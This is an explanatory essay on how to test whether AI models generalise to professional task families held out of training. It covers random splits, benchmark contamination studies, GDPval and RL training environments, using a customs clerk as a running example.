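# Testing AI generalisation on unseen professional tasks, and comparing the errors with a human expert's

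## Training, testing and the meaning of an unseen task

Generalisation, in machine learning, is a system's ability to perform well on cases that its training did not include. It matters for professional work because no training programme can include every task that a law firm, a hospital or a customs office will produce. A high test score is weak evidence of generalisation, because it could reflect either a skill that carries over to new work or training on tasks much like the ones in the test. One way to tell which is to keep a whole kind of work out of training and then test the model on it. The model's errors are further evidence, particularly when the work is unlike anything in its training and when an expert has done the same work. Both kinds of evidence depend on knowing what the model was trained on.

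### How a model is trained

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine what text it produces. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next word or word fragment in an enormous collection of web pages, books and code, and the training program adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. The collection includes tariff schedules, accounting textbooks and court judgments. After pretraining, the model does not yet follow instructions reliably, because it has been trained to continue text rather than carry out requests. Developers therefore fine-tune it on a smaller collection of requests paired with good responses.

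Reinforcement learning (RL) comes next. The model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader can be a program that checks whether code passes its tests, or a second model that applies an expert's marking criteria. Developers run this training in RL environments, which are simulated workplaces or problem sets. An environment for a customs office might contain a folder of invoices, a copy of the tariff, a form to fill in and a program that compares the completed form with the right answer.

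Some of these environments now come from professional work. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) credit startups that specialise in RL environments with much of the past year's improvement in single-domain benchmarks, which suggests that the same industry supplies both training environments and tests. OpenAI's launch page for its flagship model *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) mentions targeted training for professional environments alongside pretraining and reinforcement learning.

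Researchers disagree about how far such training generalises. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that current reasoning models can automate any domain where the pretrained model knows enough about the subject and correctness can be checked exactly. In other domains, it argued, the models remain limited to the kinds of reasoning they have practised. If that is right, training a model on ten professions should improve its performance in an eleventh only a little.

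### Benchmarks and the random split

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that testers apply in the same way to different models. The standard safeguard against memorisation is a random split. For example, a developer with 10,000 past customs classifications might shuffle them, train a model on 8,000 and test it on the other 2,000. No test item appears in training, so a model that had only memorised its training items would fail.

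But shuffling also makes the two piles resemble each other. If 250 of the decisions concern footwear, about 200 land in the training pile and about 50 in the test. The model faces new boots, and it has practised on boots two hundred times. In symbols, if both piles are random draws from one distribution P, the test score estimates

accuracy(P) = the probability that the model solves x, for x drawn from P.

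A bigger test gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on P, but it still measures only accuracy on P. If next year's work comes from another distribution Q, accuracy on Q can differ from accuracy on P by as much as the total variation distance between them, which is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any one set of cases. This bound is small when P and Q are nearly the same, but it is close to 1 when Q covers a different profession, so the score on P then guarantees almost nothing about accuracy on Q.

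The ARC Prize Foundation encountered this problem with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The Foundation kept the scored puzzles private, which prevented models from memorising them. But a developer could still have a model invent puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the successful reasoning. This loop can run to millions of puzzles, at which point the training data includes some that closely resemble the private ones.

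The Foundation believes that models have been trained on ARC material, by accident or by design. As evidence, it reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of bare integers with no mention of ARC, yet used ARC's colour code in its reasoning, with 3 for green and 6 for magenta. This is good evidence that the model's training included ARC material, but it does not show how much that material contributed to its score. For ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions, the Foundation deliberately made the private games unlike the public ones.

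By September 2026, models were reaching near-perfect scores on hard public benchmarks within months of their release. When ARC-AGI-3 opened in March 2026, every frontier model scored below 1%. In September, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra, run with OpenAI's own harness (the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions). OpenAI also reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 95.0% on ARC-AGI-2, where the winners of the 2025 competition had reached 24% with a small model.

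### The customs clerk

A customs clerk receives a file with an invoice, a product sheet and the tariff schedule, the legal list that gives every kind of goods a code and a duty rate. The clerk works out what the goods are, finds the headings that might apply, checks the notes that exclude goods from a heading, chooses a code and writes a short justification. All of this work, from reading the file to writing the justification, is a task. Each decision or action within it, such as checking the exclusion notes, is a step.

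A task family is a set of tasks that share a procedure, tools and body of knowledge, so that learning some of them helps directly with the rest. Tariff classification is one family. Boots and cheese fall under different headings, but a clerk who can classify boots already knows much of what is needed to classify cheese. Reviewing a commercial lease belongs to another family. Working out the customs value of a shipment is harder to place, because it is done in the same office and from the same file as classification, but mostly under different rules. Deciding where a family ends takes some judgement, which the test's designers have to disclose.

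Tariff classification is a held-out family for a model if the model's training included no member of the family and no close equivalent. The model may have read the tariff schedule in pretraining, because the schedule is background knowledge and contains no worked examples of the task. Training on published rulings, however, means the family is no longer held out, since customs authorities post past decisions online with the goods, the code and the reasons. The same is true of training on reworded versions of these cases, which is known as soft contamination. Because the rulings are public, tariff classification is a good illustration but would be a poor choice for a real test. If training on other families makes a model better at a family that was held out, the improvement is called transfer.

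Now suppose one step changes. The office has always put a gift set under the code of the item that gives the set its main character, so a box with a teapot, four cups and a small electric milk frother goes in as ceramic tableware. Under a new ruling, invented for this example, any set with a powered device takes the device's code. The ruling is in the file, but the clerk's habit now produces the wrong answer.

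A novel step is one that no procedure met in training completes correctly, but that can be worked out from the materials supplied. Both conditions are needed. An invoice with 300 lines is laborious but contains no novel step, because the procedure learned in training works on every line. If the file left out a ruling needed to choose the right code, a wrong code would show only that a clerk had failed to guess the right one.

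Even a family that the solver knows thoroughly can contain a new step, as in the clerk's case. A new family can also consist mostly of familiar work. For example, a model that had never classified goods might have learned to search a schedule and apply exclusions while training on tax returns. Testers who record only whether the family was new will miss this, and may credit a model with adapting when it had little to adapt to.

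### Chollet's levels of generalisation

François Chollet, who designed the ARC puzzles, set out a scale for such cases in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He observed that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill on a fixed task by giving it enough built-in knowledge or training data, so performance on that task is weak evidence of how the system would cope with a different one. He therefore graded generalisation by how far the new situation lies from the old ones.

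| Level | What the system can handle | The clerk's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Local | New cases from a known distribution that training sampled densely | Another shipment of boots |
| Broad | A wide category of related tasks, including situations that nobody foresaw, without further human help | Any customs work, including the new ruling on gift sets |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones | A move to a laboratory, to devise a classification for unknown minerals |

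A random split measures local generalisation. A held-out professional family measures roughly broad generalisation. The model has not trained on the work, but the work still consists of documents, spreadsheets and written rules, and the model has trained on plenty of those.

Chollet also distinguished situations that are new only to the system from those that are also new to its developers. He called the ability to handle the second kind developer-aware generalisation. Suppose a developer hears about the gift-set ruling early and builds an RL environment with a thousand invented rulings about sets, or adds a line to the harness telling the model to look for recent rulings. The model has still never seen this ruling, but the developer did much of the adapting.

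The ARC Prize Foundation applies the idea by keeping specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, and one of its own tests shows why. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of its public games, then tried the harnesses on the rest. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0.0% on another.

This standard is difficult to meet in professional work, because developers can anticipate tasks from fields such as accounting and law and pay accountants and lawyers for training material. A tester can still look for a family of tasks that the developer did not prepare for, but this requires some knowledge of what the developer did.

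### Turning professional work into a test

Most professional work has no answer key, so a test needs another standard. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, uses the work of a human expert. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and selected the mostly digital occupations with the largest total pay in each, 44 in all. Practitioners with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and a deliverable such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Reviewers checked each task at least three times, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours.

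For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation received the request, the files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, and ranked them. A single comparison took over an hour. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Experts who graded the same deliverable agreed 71% of the time, so a single verdict is weak evidence. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, matched or beat the human deliverable in 47.6% of comparisons.

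That figure is now out of date, but the study's design still matters, especially the detail in the briefs. Graders rated 89% of the briefs as well specified, and Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail affected performance. They cut the briefs to 42% of their length on average, removing hints about where in the files to find the data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. They tested only one model, on an earlier version of the 220 tasks, so the size of the drop can't be applied to the published scores.

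The direction matters most to anyone interested in novel steps, because a detailed brief can do the step for the solver. If the tea-set file opened with a note that the set now takes the frother's code, the clerk would have nothing left to work out.

The models' most common reasons for losing also have little to do with whether a task is new, though they would be real faults in an employee. Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not followed instructions, and GPT-5 because of formatting. A prompt that made GPT-5 check its layouts, among other things, raised its win rate by five percentage points.

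The latest GDPval standings come from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Claude Opus 5.5 led in late November 2026 with 1866 points, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full at 1857 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1856. The margins of error are about 26 points either way, so the three are effectively tied. The points are Elo ratings, in which the gap between two models predicts how often one beats the other. According to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, a panel of judges compares the deliverables in pairs, and the scale is anchored to a DeepSeek model at 1600. Under the conventional Elo formula, Claude Opus 5.5's 266-point lead over that model means winning about 82% of comparisons with it. Because the scale is now anchored to a model instead of an expert, nobody can convert these ratings into the older win rates or use them to tell whether the leading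 models have overtaken the professionals.

OpenAI published the prompts and reference files of 220 tasks in 2025, and Artificial Analysis tests models on 220 tasks from the GDPval dataset. Every model near the top of the Artificial Analysis table came out about a year after OpenAI published the tasks. The developers may have trained their models on those tasks, on rewordings of them, or on new tasks from the same 44 occupations, and readers could not tell which from the rating.

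Kan and colleagues, who are promoting a rival benchmark, call GDPval "woefully inadequate" for today's models, partly because it was designed before AI agents were widely used. When their own benchmark launched in November 2026, the best model scored 12%, and almost every model scored zero in finance and law. A harder test is useful for ranking strong models, but difficulty doesn't make its tasks unseen, because developers can train for hard tests too.

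Other test makers grade responses against a rubric, a list of criteria written by experts. GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long professional documents, gives a response credit only if it meets every criterion. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored highest on it, with 33.2%. *The AI Productivity Index* (Bencheck, Vidgen and colleagues, 2025) used about 15 criteria per case and gave partial credit for meeting some of them. GPT-5 scored highest, with 67.0%.

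Bencheck and colleagues describe their 400 scored cases as a held-out set, which is right in the usual sense because the cases are secret. But developers know that all 400 come from investment banking, management consulting, corporate law and primary care, and the same team has published 100 more cases from these jobs, on which GPT-5 scored 65.7%. A developer who bought several thousand banking cases to train on could expect a better score on the secret ones, but would learn very little about how the model would do in a customs office.

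## Why an unseen task family tells more than a public benchmark

Suppose a model classifies 90% of the goods correctly on a public customs benchmark. The score could come from general skill or from coverage, meaning how much the training included tasks similar to those in the test. Real models probably have some of both, but treating them as rival explanations lets us compare what each predicts.

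1. A model with general skill will probably score highly on the public benchmark.
2. A model whose training covered the benchmark's tasks will probably score highly too, even if it has little general skill.
3. A high public score is therefore weak evidence for either explanation.
4. On a held-out family, general skill still helps, but practice on other families helps much less.
5. A high score on a held-out family is therefore strong evidence of general skill.

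The fourth premise is the easiest to attack because it can fail in two ways. The task family might not have been held out. Or practice on enough other families might produce a general skill, in which case the two explanations would no longer conflict.

### The comparison in numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much each result should count. If S stands for general skill and C for coverage,

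odds of S against C after a result = odds before it × P(result | S) / P(result | C).

Take a tester who starts at even odds. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Result | Probability under general skill | Probability under coverage | Ratio | Even odds become |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High public score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.125 | 53% for general skill |
| High held-out score | 0.7 | 0.1 | 7 | 87.5% |
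| Low held-out score | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 25% |

A good score on the public benchmark is little evidence that a model has general skill. A good score on the held-out tasks is much stronger evidence, because a model with general skill is seven times as likely to achieve it as a model without (0.7 against 0.1). This is true even though a model with general skill is less likely to do well on the held-out tasks than on the public benchmark (0.7 against 0.9), since it may lack background knowledge in an unfamiliar field.

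Running more public benchmarks closes the gap slowly. Ten high scores in a row would multiply the odds by 1.125 ten times, which gives a ratio of about 3.2 and a probability of 76%. This assumes the results are independent, which they are not if one developer prepared its model for all ten.

### A low score on the held-out family

On the same figures, a low held-out score cuts the probability of general skill to 25%. Whatever the cause, nobody should give the model that kind of work yet. But the result does not show that the model memorised the public benchmark or lacks general skill, because the file may have omitted a rule, the harness may have lacked a spreadsheet program, or the family may be harder for experts as well as for models.

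A low score also does not show that the model could not learn the work. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents improve with experience at business tasks, has 24 groups, each with five training tasks and five held-out ones. *GDPevo* warns that if the two sets are unrelated, an agent's failure to improve shows only that training gave it nothing to transfer. If the training tasks instead demonstrate the exact procedure in the test, it warns, an improvement may only reflect the reuse of a template.

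According to *The Animal-AI Environment* (2019), psychologists who test animals interpret a result in light of the animal's evolutionary history, earlier training and familiarity with the apparatus, and they rule out other ways of succeeding before they credit the animal with a skill. The paper applies this reasoning to AI agents. If two agents differ in both their learning algorithm and their training curriculum, nobody can attribute a difference in their scores on a common test to the algorithm alone.

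### Soft contamination

Experimental evidence indicates that coverage alone can raise a score. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched a model's training data for reworded versions of benchmark items, then measured how training on such items affects scores. They chose Olmo 3 because its developers publish the training data.

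A training example is a semantic duplicate of a test item if learning to solve the example is enough to solve the item. For example, one problem in MBPP, a benchmark of short Python exercises, is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Olmo 3's training data includes a function that does the same job by a different method, so a search for long matching strings would not find the duplicate.

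The search covered all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text. An embedding model turned each text into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. For each test item, the team took candidates from the closest 0.1% of the training data and had a language model judge which were true duplicates. A stronger model then rechecked the duplicates it found. The team also labelled 190 pairs by hand. The first judge wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates but missed up to 30% of the pairs in which one problem contained the other, so the duplicate counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

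The team found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a competitive programming site, and for every problem in MBPP. The closest match was a duplicate for only 28% of the CodeForces problems, so the team had to check more candidates to find the rest.

Developers try to remove test items from their training data. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the published methods for GPT-3, GPT-4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Olmo 3, along with some standard alternatives, and ran them on the duplicates they had confirmed. No single method removed more than 6.5%. All the methods together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

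Some teams now check training data for similar meaning as well as matching strings. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes using both methods to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks. A filter like this can catch copies and paraphrases, but it is not designed to remove new tasks of the same kind as the test, which holding out a task family requires.

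Spiesberger and colleagues ran a second set of experiments to test whether duplicates raise scores. They split each of three benchmarks in half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on copies of one half, and tested it on the original items of both halves and on a control benchmark from a related field. The control for MuSR, a set of reasoning problems told as short stories, was TrueDetective, a set of detective puzzles. The control for ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, was ARC-Challenge, a science quiz unrelated to Chollet's ARC. The control for MBPP, a set of Python exercises, was HumanEval, another set of Python exercises. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training on reworded copies. Ranges cover different degrees of rewording.

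| Benchmark | Before | Seen half, after | Unseen half, after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 85.7–87.5 | 86.0–87.9 | 28.3, then 28.3–29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 28.0–39.2 | 28.4–36.8 | 50.1, then 49.3–50.7 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 55.1 | 53.6 | 55.3, then 67.0 |

Training a model on reworded copies of 125 MuSR problems raised its accuracy by about 20 points, both on those problems and on the 125 it had not practised. Exact copies had the same effect. Training on the non-duplicate texts closest in meaning barely helped, so a shared topic does not explain the gain. A tester who had kept the second 125 problems secret would have seen a large improvement on unseen items and could easily have mistaken it for better general reasoning. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the gain extended to the rest of the benchmark but not to the control.

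Results on the other two benchmarks were less clear. Reworded ZebraLogic puzzles hardly improved accuracy, and the most heavily altered set lowered it by more than eight points. That comparison was also compromised because Olmo 3's training data already contained exact copies of about half of ZebraLogic, an error its developers have since fixed. On MBPP, accuracy on the control also rose, by almost 12 points, which looks like ordinary transfer from one set of Python exercises to another.

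Fine-tuning only on duplicates is artificial, so the team also tested a more realistic proportion. About 40% of the closest 0.1% of matches for MBPP were duplicates, or about 4 in every 10,000 training examples for any one test item. At that rate, covering half of MuSR meant mixing 500 reworded problems into 9,500 ordinary training examples. After ten passes through this mixture, three small models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half than the same models trained on clean data.

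For Olmo 3, part of that gap came from the clean model getting worse during training, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%. A larger problem is that the team based the amount of duplication on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises of a kind found all over the internet, but found nothing like a MuSR problem in the Olmo 3 data they searched. So the experiment shows what would happen to MuSR if it were as widely duplicated as MBPP.

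The control benchmarks are the weakest part of the study, as Spiesberger and colleagues admit. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where random guessing scores about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement. A science quiz is also a poor control for logic puzzles. The study therefore gives good evidence that coverage can raise scores on the unseen items of a benchmark, but only weak evidence that it doesn't raise scores on other benchmarks. It also leaves out RL environments, which matter most for professional tasks.

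### Training every model on the test task

Training data can cover the kind of task a benchmark tests without containing any of the test items, even in reworded form. For example, a developer might add exam-style questions to pretraining, or choose the mix of training data by its effect on benchmark scores. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) treat such practices as acceptable, or at least unavoidable, but show that they distort comparisons between models.

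They tested 56 models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and fitted the equation

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is the amount of computation in pretraining, c is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above chance, α is the rate at which it then rises, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of a newer model over an older one with the same amount of pretraining. θ was 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and 19 on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics.

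The researchers then gave every model the same practice, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks before MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems before GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on both tests and was no longer statistically significant. Giving the practice only to older models produced a gap about as large as the original.

They also looked at two benchmarks on which the newer models had no clear advantage. When they rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format, the newer models outperformed the older ones. The content had not changed, so memorised answers are an unlikely explanation. The newer models had probably practised more on multiple-choice questions.

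Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore recommend training all the models on the test task before comparing them. If that works, a tester could compare models fairly without finding tasks that none of them has seen. This is a sensible method for a firm choosing a model to fine-tune. But after this training, the test can no longer measure how well a model copes without practice, which is the purpose of a held-out test.

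It would also be hard to apply to professional work. The tester has to fine-tune every model in the same way, which is seldom possible with closed models. The tester also needs a training set. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours, so a thousand such tasks would represent about 7,000 hours of expert work.

### Correlated scores

A model that does well on one public benchmark tends to do well on others, so the benchmarks together may already measure something general, in which case a held-out task family would add little.

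The best evidence on this comes from a follow-up by the same group, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026). The researchers ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and measured how closely the rankings agreed with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of models in the same order and −1 if they put every pair in opposite orders. When they tested the models without further training, the average τ was 0.52, so two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time. When they first fine-tuned each model on the benchmark's own training set, the average rose to 0.76, or about 88% of pairs. A single underlying factor then accounted for 86% of the variation in scores.

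So there does seem to be a general factor, and unequal preparation hides part of it. But the factor only describes how models rank after training. A customs office could know that one model will beat another at customs work and still not know whether either will get 80% of the files right or 20%. The study also included no model above 14 billion parameters, and most of its benchmarks were multiple-choice, so its results may not apply to a frontier model preparing a tax return.

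The correlation between ordinary public scores is harder to interpret. As Zhang and colleagues note, the main factor behind those scores tracks the amount of computation in pretraining. A larger pretraining run usually includes more text, so it could increase both general skill and coverage. A company can also prepare its models for all the popular benchmarks, which would make the scores rise together whether or not general skill improved. A held-out family would also help here, because if the correlation comes from general skill, the public ranking should predict how the same models rank on work that nobody prepared them for.

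### Whether anything is still unseen

A model trained on much of the public internet has been exposed to material about almost every profession, so it is fair to doubt that any task family is truly unseen. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, a podcast interview of November 2025, that it is very hard to understand how a model relies on its pretraining data. When the model makes a mistake, the reason may be that the data happened to offer less support on that point.

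A family can still count as held out if the model has read background material on it, such as the tariff schedule. The test can also be informative even if practice on neighbouring families helps somewhat. Suppose that such practice gives a model without general skill a 0.3 chance of a high score, instead of 0.1. A high score then raises the probability that the model has general skill from 50% to 70%. If the chance is 0.5, the probability rises to 58%, which is only a little better than with the public benchmark. The test gradually becomes less informative as the family gets closer to the training data, so a tester needs to estimate how close it is.

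For open models, researchers can make such an estimate by searching the training data. The MuSR result is encouraging because it suggests that some kinds of problem are rare, though a search of 1% of the pretraining data could have missed a few. For closed models, the work of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggests an indirect check. Older models improved much more than newer ones when trained on similar tasks, presumably because their earlier training had included fewer of them. If a little training greatly improves a model's results on a task family, the model had probably not been trained much on that family before. A small improvement is weaker evidence that it had, since a model that already gets nearly everything right has little room to improve.

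Spiesberger and colleagues claim that nobody has yet tested a language model on a true hold-out, by which they mean test data kept strictly separate from the training data, with the separation verified on open training data. If they are right, there is little direct evidence of how such a test would turn out.

### Whether coverage is enough

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own study. If developers can train a model on every task that anyone will pay for, a customer has no reason to care how it would do on other tasks. They concede that this objection has force, but reply that developers who take this route should say so, because they have given up the usual assumption that test data is separate from training data. They add that even perfect interpolation between known cases may not be as good as coping with new ones.

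Companies are buying coverage. In July 2026, Lazarus reported that Mercor, valued at $10 billion, had bought Deeptune, a startup that builds simulated workplaces for AI agents to practise in (*AI unicorn Mercor acquires Deeptune after founder Brendan Foody backed the startup*, 2026). Mechanize, which sells RL environments to the leading AI laboratories, is pursuing the same business in software engineering.

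In *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, Mechanize's founders Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) wrote that RL on narrow tasks generalises poorly and that a model's performance deteriorates quickly outside the situations it has trained on. They propose far more RL, across thousands of varied environments, and expect this to produce models that adapt to new tasks much as GPT-3 did. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, learned from such a large and varied body of text that it could pick up many tasks from a few examples.

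Barnett and colleagues estimate the practice needed at roughly 10,000 years, counted as the time a person would take to do the same tasks. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 trained on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years at five minutes each. To get enough material, they propose replication training, in which a model receives a detailed specification and must reproduce an existing program's behaviour exactly. A computer can grade the result by comparing the two programs. They acknowledge that good tests are hard to write, that programmers seldom have to copy software exactly, and that the resulting models might still be poor at management and planning outside software.

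The figure of 10,000 years is an estimate of how much practice would bring spending on RL up to the level of spending on pretraining. It came with no separate evidence that this much practice would produce general skill. The prediction is that a model will gain general skill once its training covers enough environments, and the obvious way to check is to test the model on a task family outside its thousands of training environments.

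Sutskever was more sceptical. He told Patel that today's models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and he suspected that developers, perhaps unintentionally, choose RL environments that will improve scores on well-known tests. He said that together these could explain why models did so well on tests while their economic effect lagged behind. He compared the models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He and Patel both expected a student who practised for only 100 hours and also did very well to have the better career. This is an informed opinion about the models of late 2025, and he gave no measurements to support it.

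A month later, in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel (2025), treated the developers' spending as evidence of what they believe about their models. If a model could soon learn on the job as people do, developers would have little reason to pay for teaching it Excel and web browsing in advance. He quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who attributes benchmark gains partly to "billions of dollars spent paying PhDs, MDs, and other experts" for questions and worked answers.

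Patel accepts that for common tools such as browsers, it would be cheaper to train a model once, centrally, than separately for every customer, even if the model learns quickly on the job. But he argues that most jobs depend heavily on knowledge specific to one company or even one day. His example is a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. When an AI researcher said it would be easy to train a model for that, Patel answered that no laboratory would find it worthwhile to build a training programme for its own slides, and then another for the next small task.

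A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that training covers 95% of the steps in a job, and that each task has 20 steps. If the uncovered steps are spread randomly across tasks, 64% of tasks will contain at least one (1 − 0.95²⁰). In practice they probably cluster in unusual cases, so the share would be lower. A customs office that handles the same few hundred products every month might see very few such cases. Coverage may well be enough there, and a random split of the office's past cases would be the right test, because next month's work will look like last month's. The case for a held-out task family is strongest where the work changes often or differs between employers.

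In 2026 the argument turned partly to which environments to build. In May, Mechanize introduced GBA Eval, which gives a coding agent 24 hours to write an emulator for the Game Boy Advance handheld console from scratch. The company says that public evaluations sometimes overestimate and sometimes underestimate how well models can program, according to *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. In August, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Google was discussing a deal worth about $1.5 billion to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff. The report also named Patel as an investor in Mechanize, so he has a financial interest in the approach he criticises.

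Researchers disagree about what to scale. The position paper *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* argues for environments with different underlying rules, because adding tasks under the same rules leaves agents brittle when an interface or a feedback signal changes. Microsoft Research's *Echoverse* (2026) favours realistic environments that target what agents lack over a large number of environments. Early results are mixed. Mehta (2026), in *Corecraft*, reported that training in one simulated customer-support workplace improved abilities beyond it. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, found only limited transfer to unfamiliar environments, partly because the interfaces did not match.

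## Choosing the task families and keeping them unseen

A task can be unseen because one document in it, such as an invoice, is new, or because the whole profession is new to the model. According to the survey *Generalizability of Large Language Model-Based Agents* (2025), studies claim generalisation at different levels of detail, which makes their claims ambiguous. Test designers therefore have to decide before writing any tasks how much those tasks should differ from the training data.

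### How far from the training

For a model trained on tariff classification, the choices might look like this.

| What is new | Example | What a high score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Another shipment of boots | The model can repeat a practised procedure on new cases |
| Template | Checking a code that a colleague chose, instead of choosing one | It can use the procedure in another form |
| Workflow | Working out the customs value of the same shipment | It can do related work with the same files and software |
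| Occupation | Reviewing a commercial lease | Its skill with documents and rules extends beyond customs |
| Occupation, tools and rules | Running a seed bank's loan desk, with software and regulations written for the test | It can work out an unfamiliar job from the materials supplied |

New items and new templates belong to the family the model trained on, so they can't test transfer. A new workflow is a borderline case. Customs valuation counts as a held-out family only if practice at classification doesn't help with it directly.

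A high score is stronger evidence of generalisation when the task is further from the training tasks, but a low score is harder to interpret. A model that fails at the seed bank may have misread the regulations, struggled with the software or lacked some botany. Testing at several distances is therefore worthwhile, because it shows where the scores drop. Suppose a model gets 85% of new shipments right, 80% of the checks on a colleague's codes and 35% of the valuations. It has learned to classify goods, but most of that skill does not extend to the rest of the office's work.

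The designer should also change one part of the task at a time, or at least record which parts changed. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026) separates changes in the request, in the tools, in what the tools return, and in all of these together. In the customs office, the tariff search might get a new name, require an extra field or return an error. A model that stops after the error may still be able to classify the goods.

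*AgentEscapeBench* (2026), at the far end of the scale, puts an agent in a themed escape room with unfamiliar tools and hidden items, so neither knowledge of a field nor a fixed workflow helps much. Sixteen models and a group of human participants attempted its 270 puzzles, and performance fell as the chains of dependent steps grew longer. But an escape room doesn't test the background knowledge that professions rely on, so a model could do well there and still be a poor trainee at the seed bank.

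The designer must also say which system has not seen the task family. *MemCo* (2026), a study of agents that pool their experience, calls an environment unseen if the agent under test gathered no experience there, even if other agents did and stored it in a shared memory. That definition suits a study of collaboration, but in a test of transfer the designer should count a shared memory of other agents' customs work as training, even though it never changed the model's parameters.

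### The unseen splits of ALFWorld and ScienceWorld

Two popular benchmarks for agents show how much the choice of distance matters. ALFWorld is a text simulation of household chores, and ScienceWorld is a text simulation of experiments from an elementary-school curriculum. Both come with an official set of held-out tasks. ALFWorld's set is called "valid unseen", and it differs from the training tasks in the layout of the rooms.

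Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, point out that both benchmarks hold out tasks only within known groups. ALFWorld has six types of chore and ScienceWorld has ten topics, and every group appears in both training and test, so on the scale above these are tests of new items. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, on ALFWorld's training tasks. It then completed 94.1% of the official unseen tasks, compared with 89.6% for a hand-written program for the same chores.

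They then built a harder split by holding out whole groups of tasks. In ALFWorld, the models trained on putting an object somewhere, cleaning an object before putting it away, and examining an object under a lamp. The held-out chores were heating an object, cooling an object, and moving two objects. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

| Model | Practised chores | Held-out chores | Held-out chores, with worked examples |
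|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3-8B | 98.6 | 34.4 | 88.5 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 61.6 | 1.6 | 73.8 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 86.3 | 21.3 | 90.2 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B-1M | 98.6 | 23.0 | 91.8 |

The first two columns of figures describe ordinary fine-tuning, and scores fall sharply from the first to the second. With the harder split, the fine-tuned Qwen 2.5-7B failed at about four in five chores of a new type. A tester who used only the official split would have missed this and concluded that the model could do household chores in general.

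For the last column, Ferraz and colleagues trained the models using software that looked up two similar past attempts for each task and put them in the prompt, so the models learned to use examples. At test time, the software drew on a memory built from 1,805 recorded attempts at heating, cooling and moving two objects. The results therefore measure how well a model learns from examples of a new chore. By the definition used here, the chores were no longer held out, because the system as a whole had worked examples of them.

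An untrained Ministral model given two examples per task from the memory completed 47.0% of the held-out chores when the examples came from the same types of chore, and 11.5% when they came only from the other three types.

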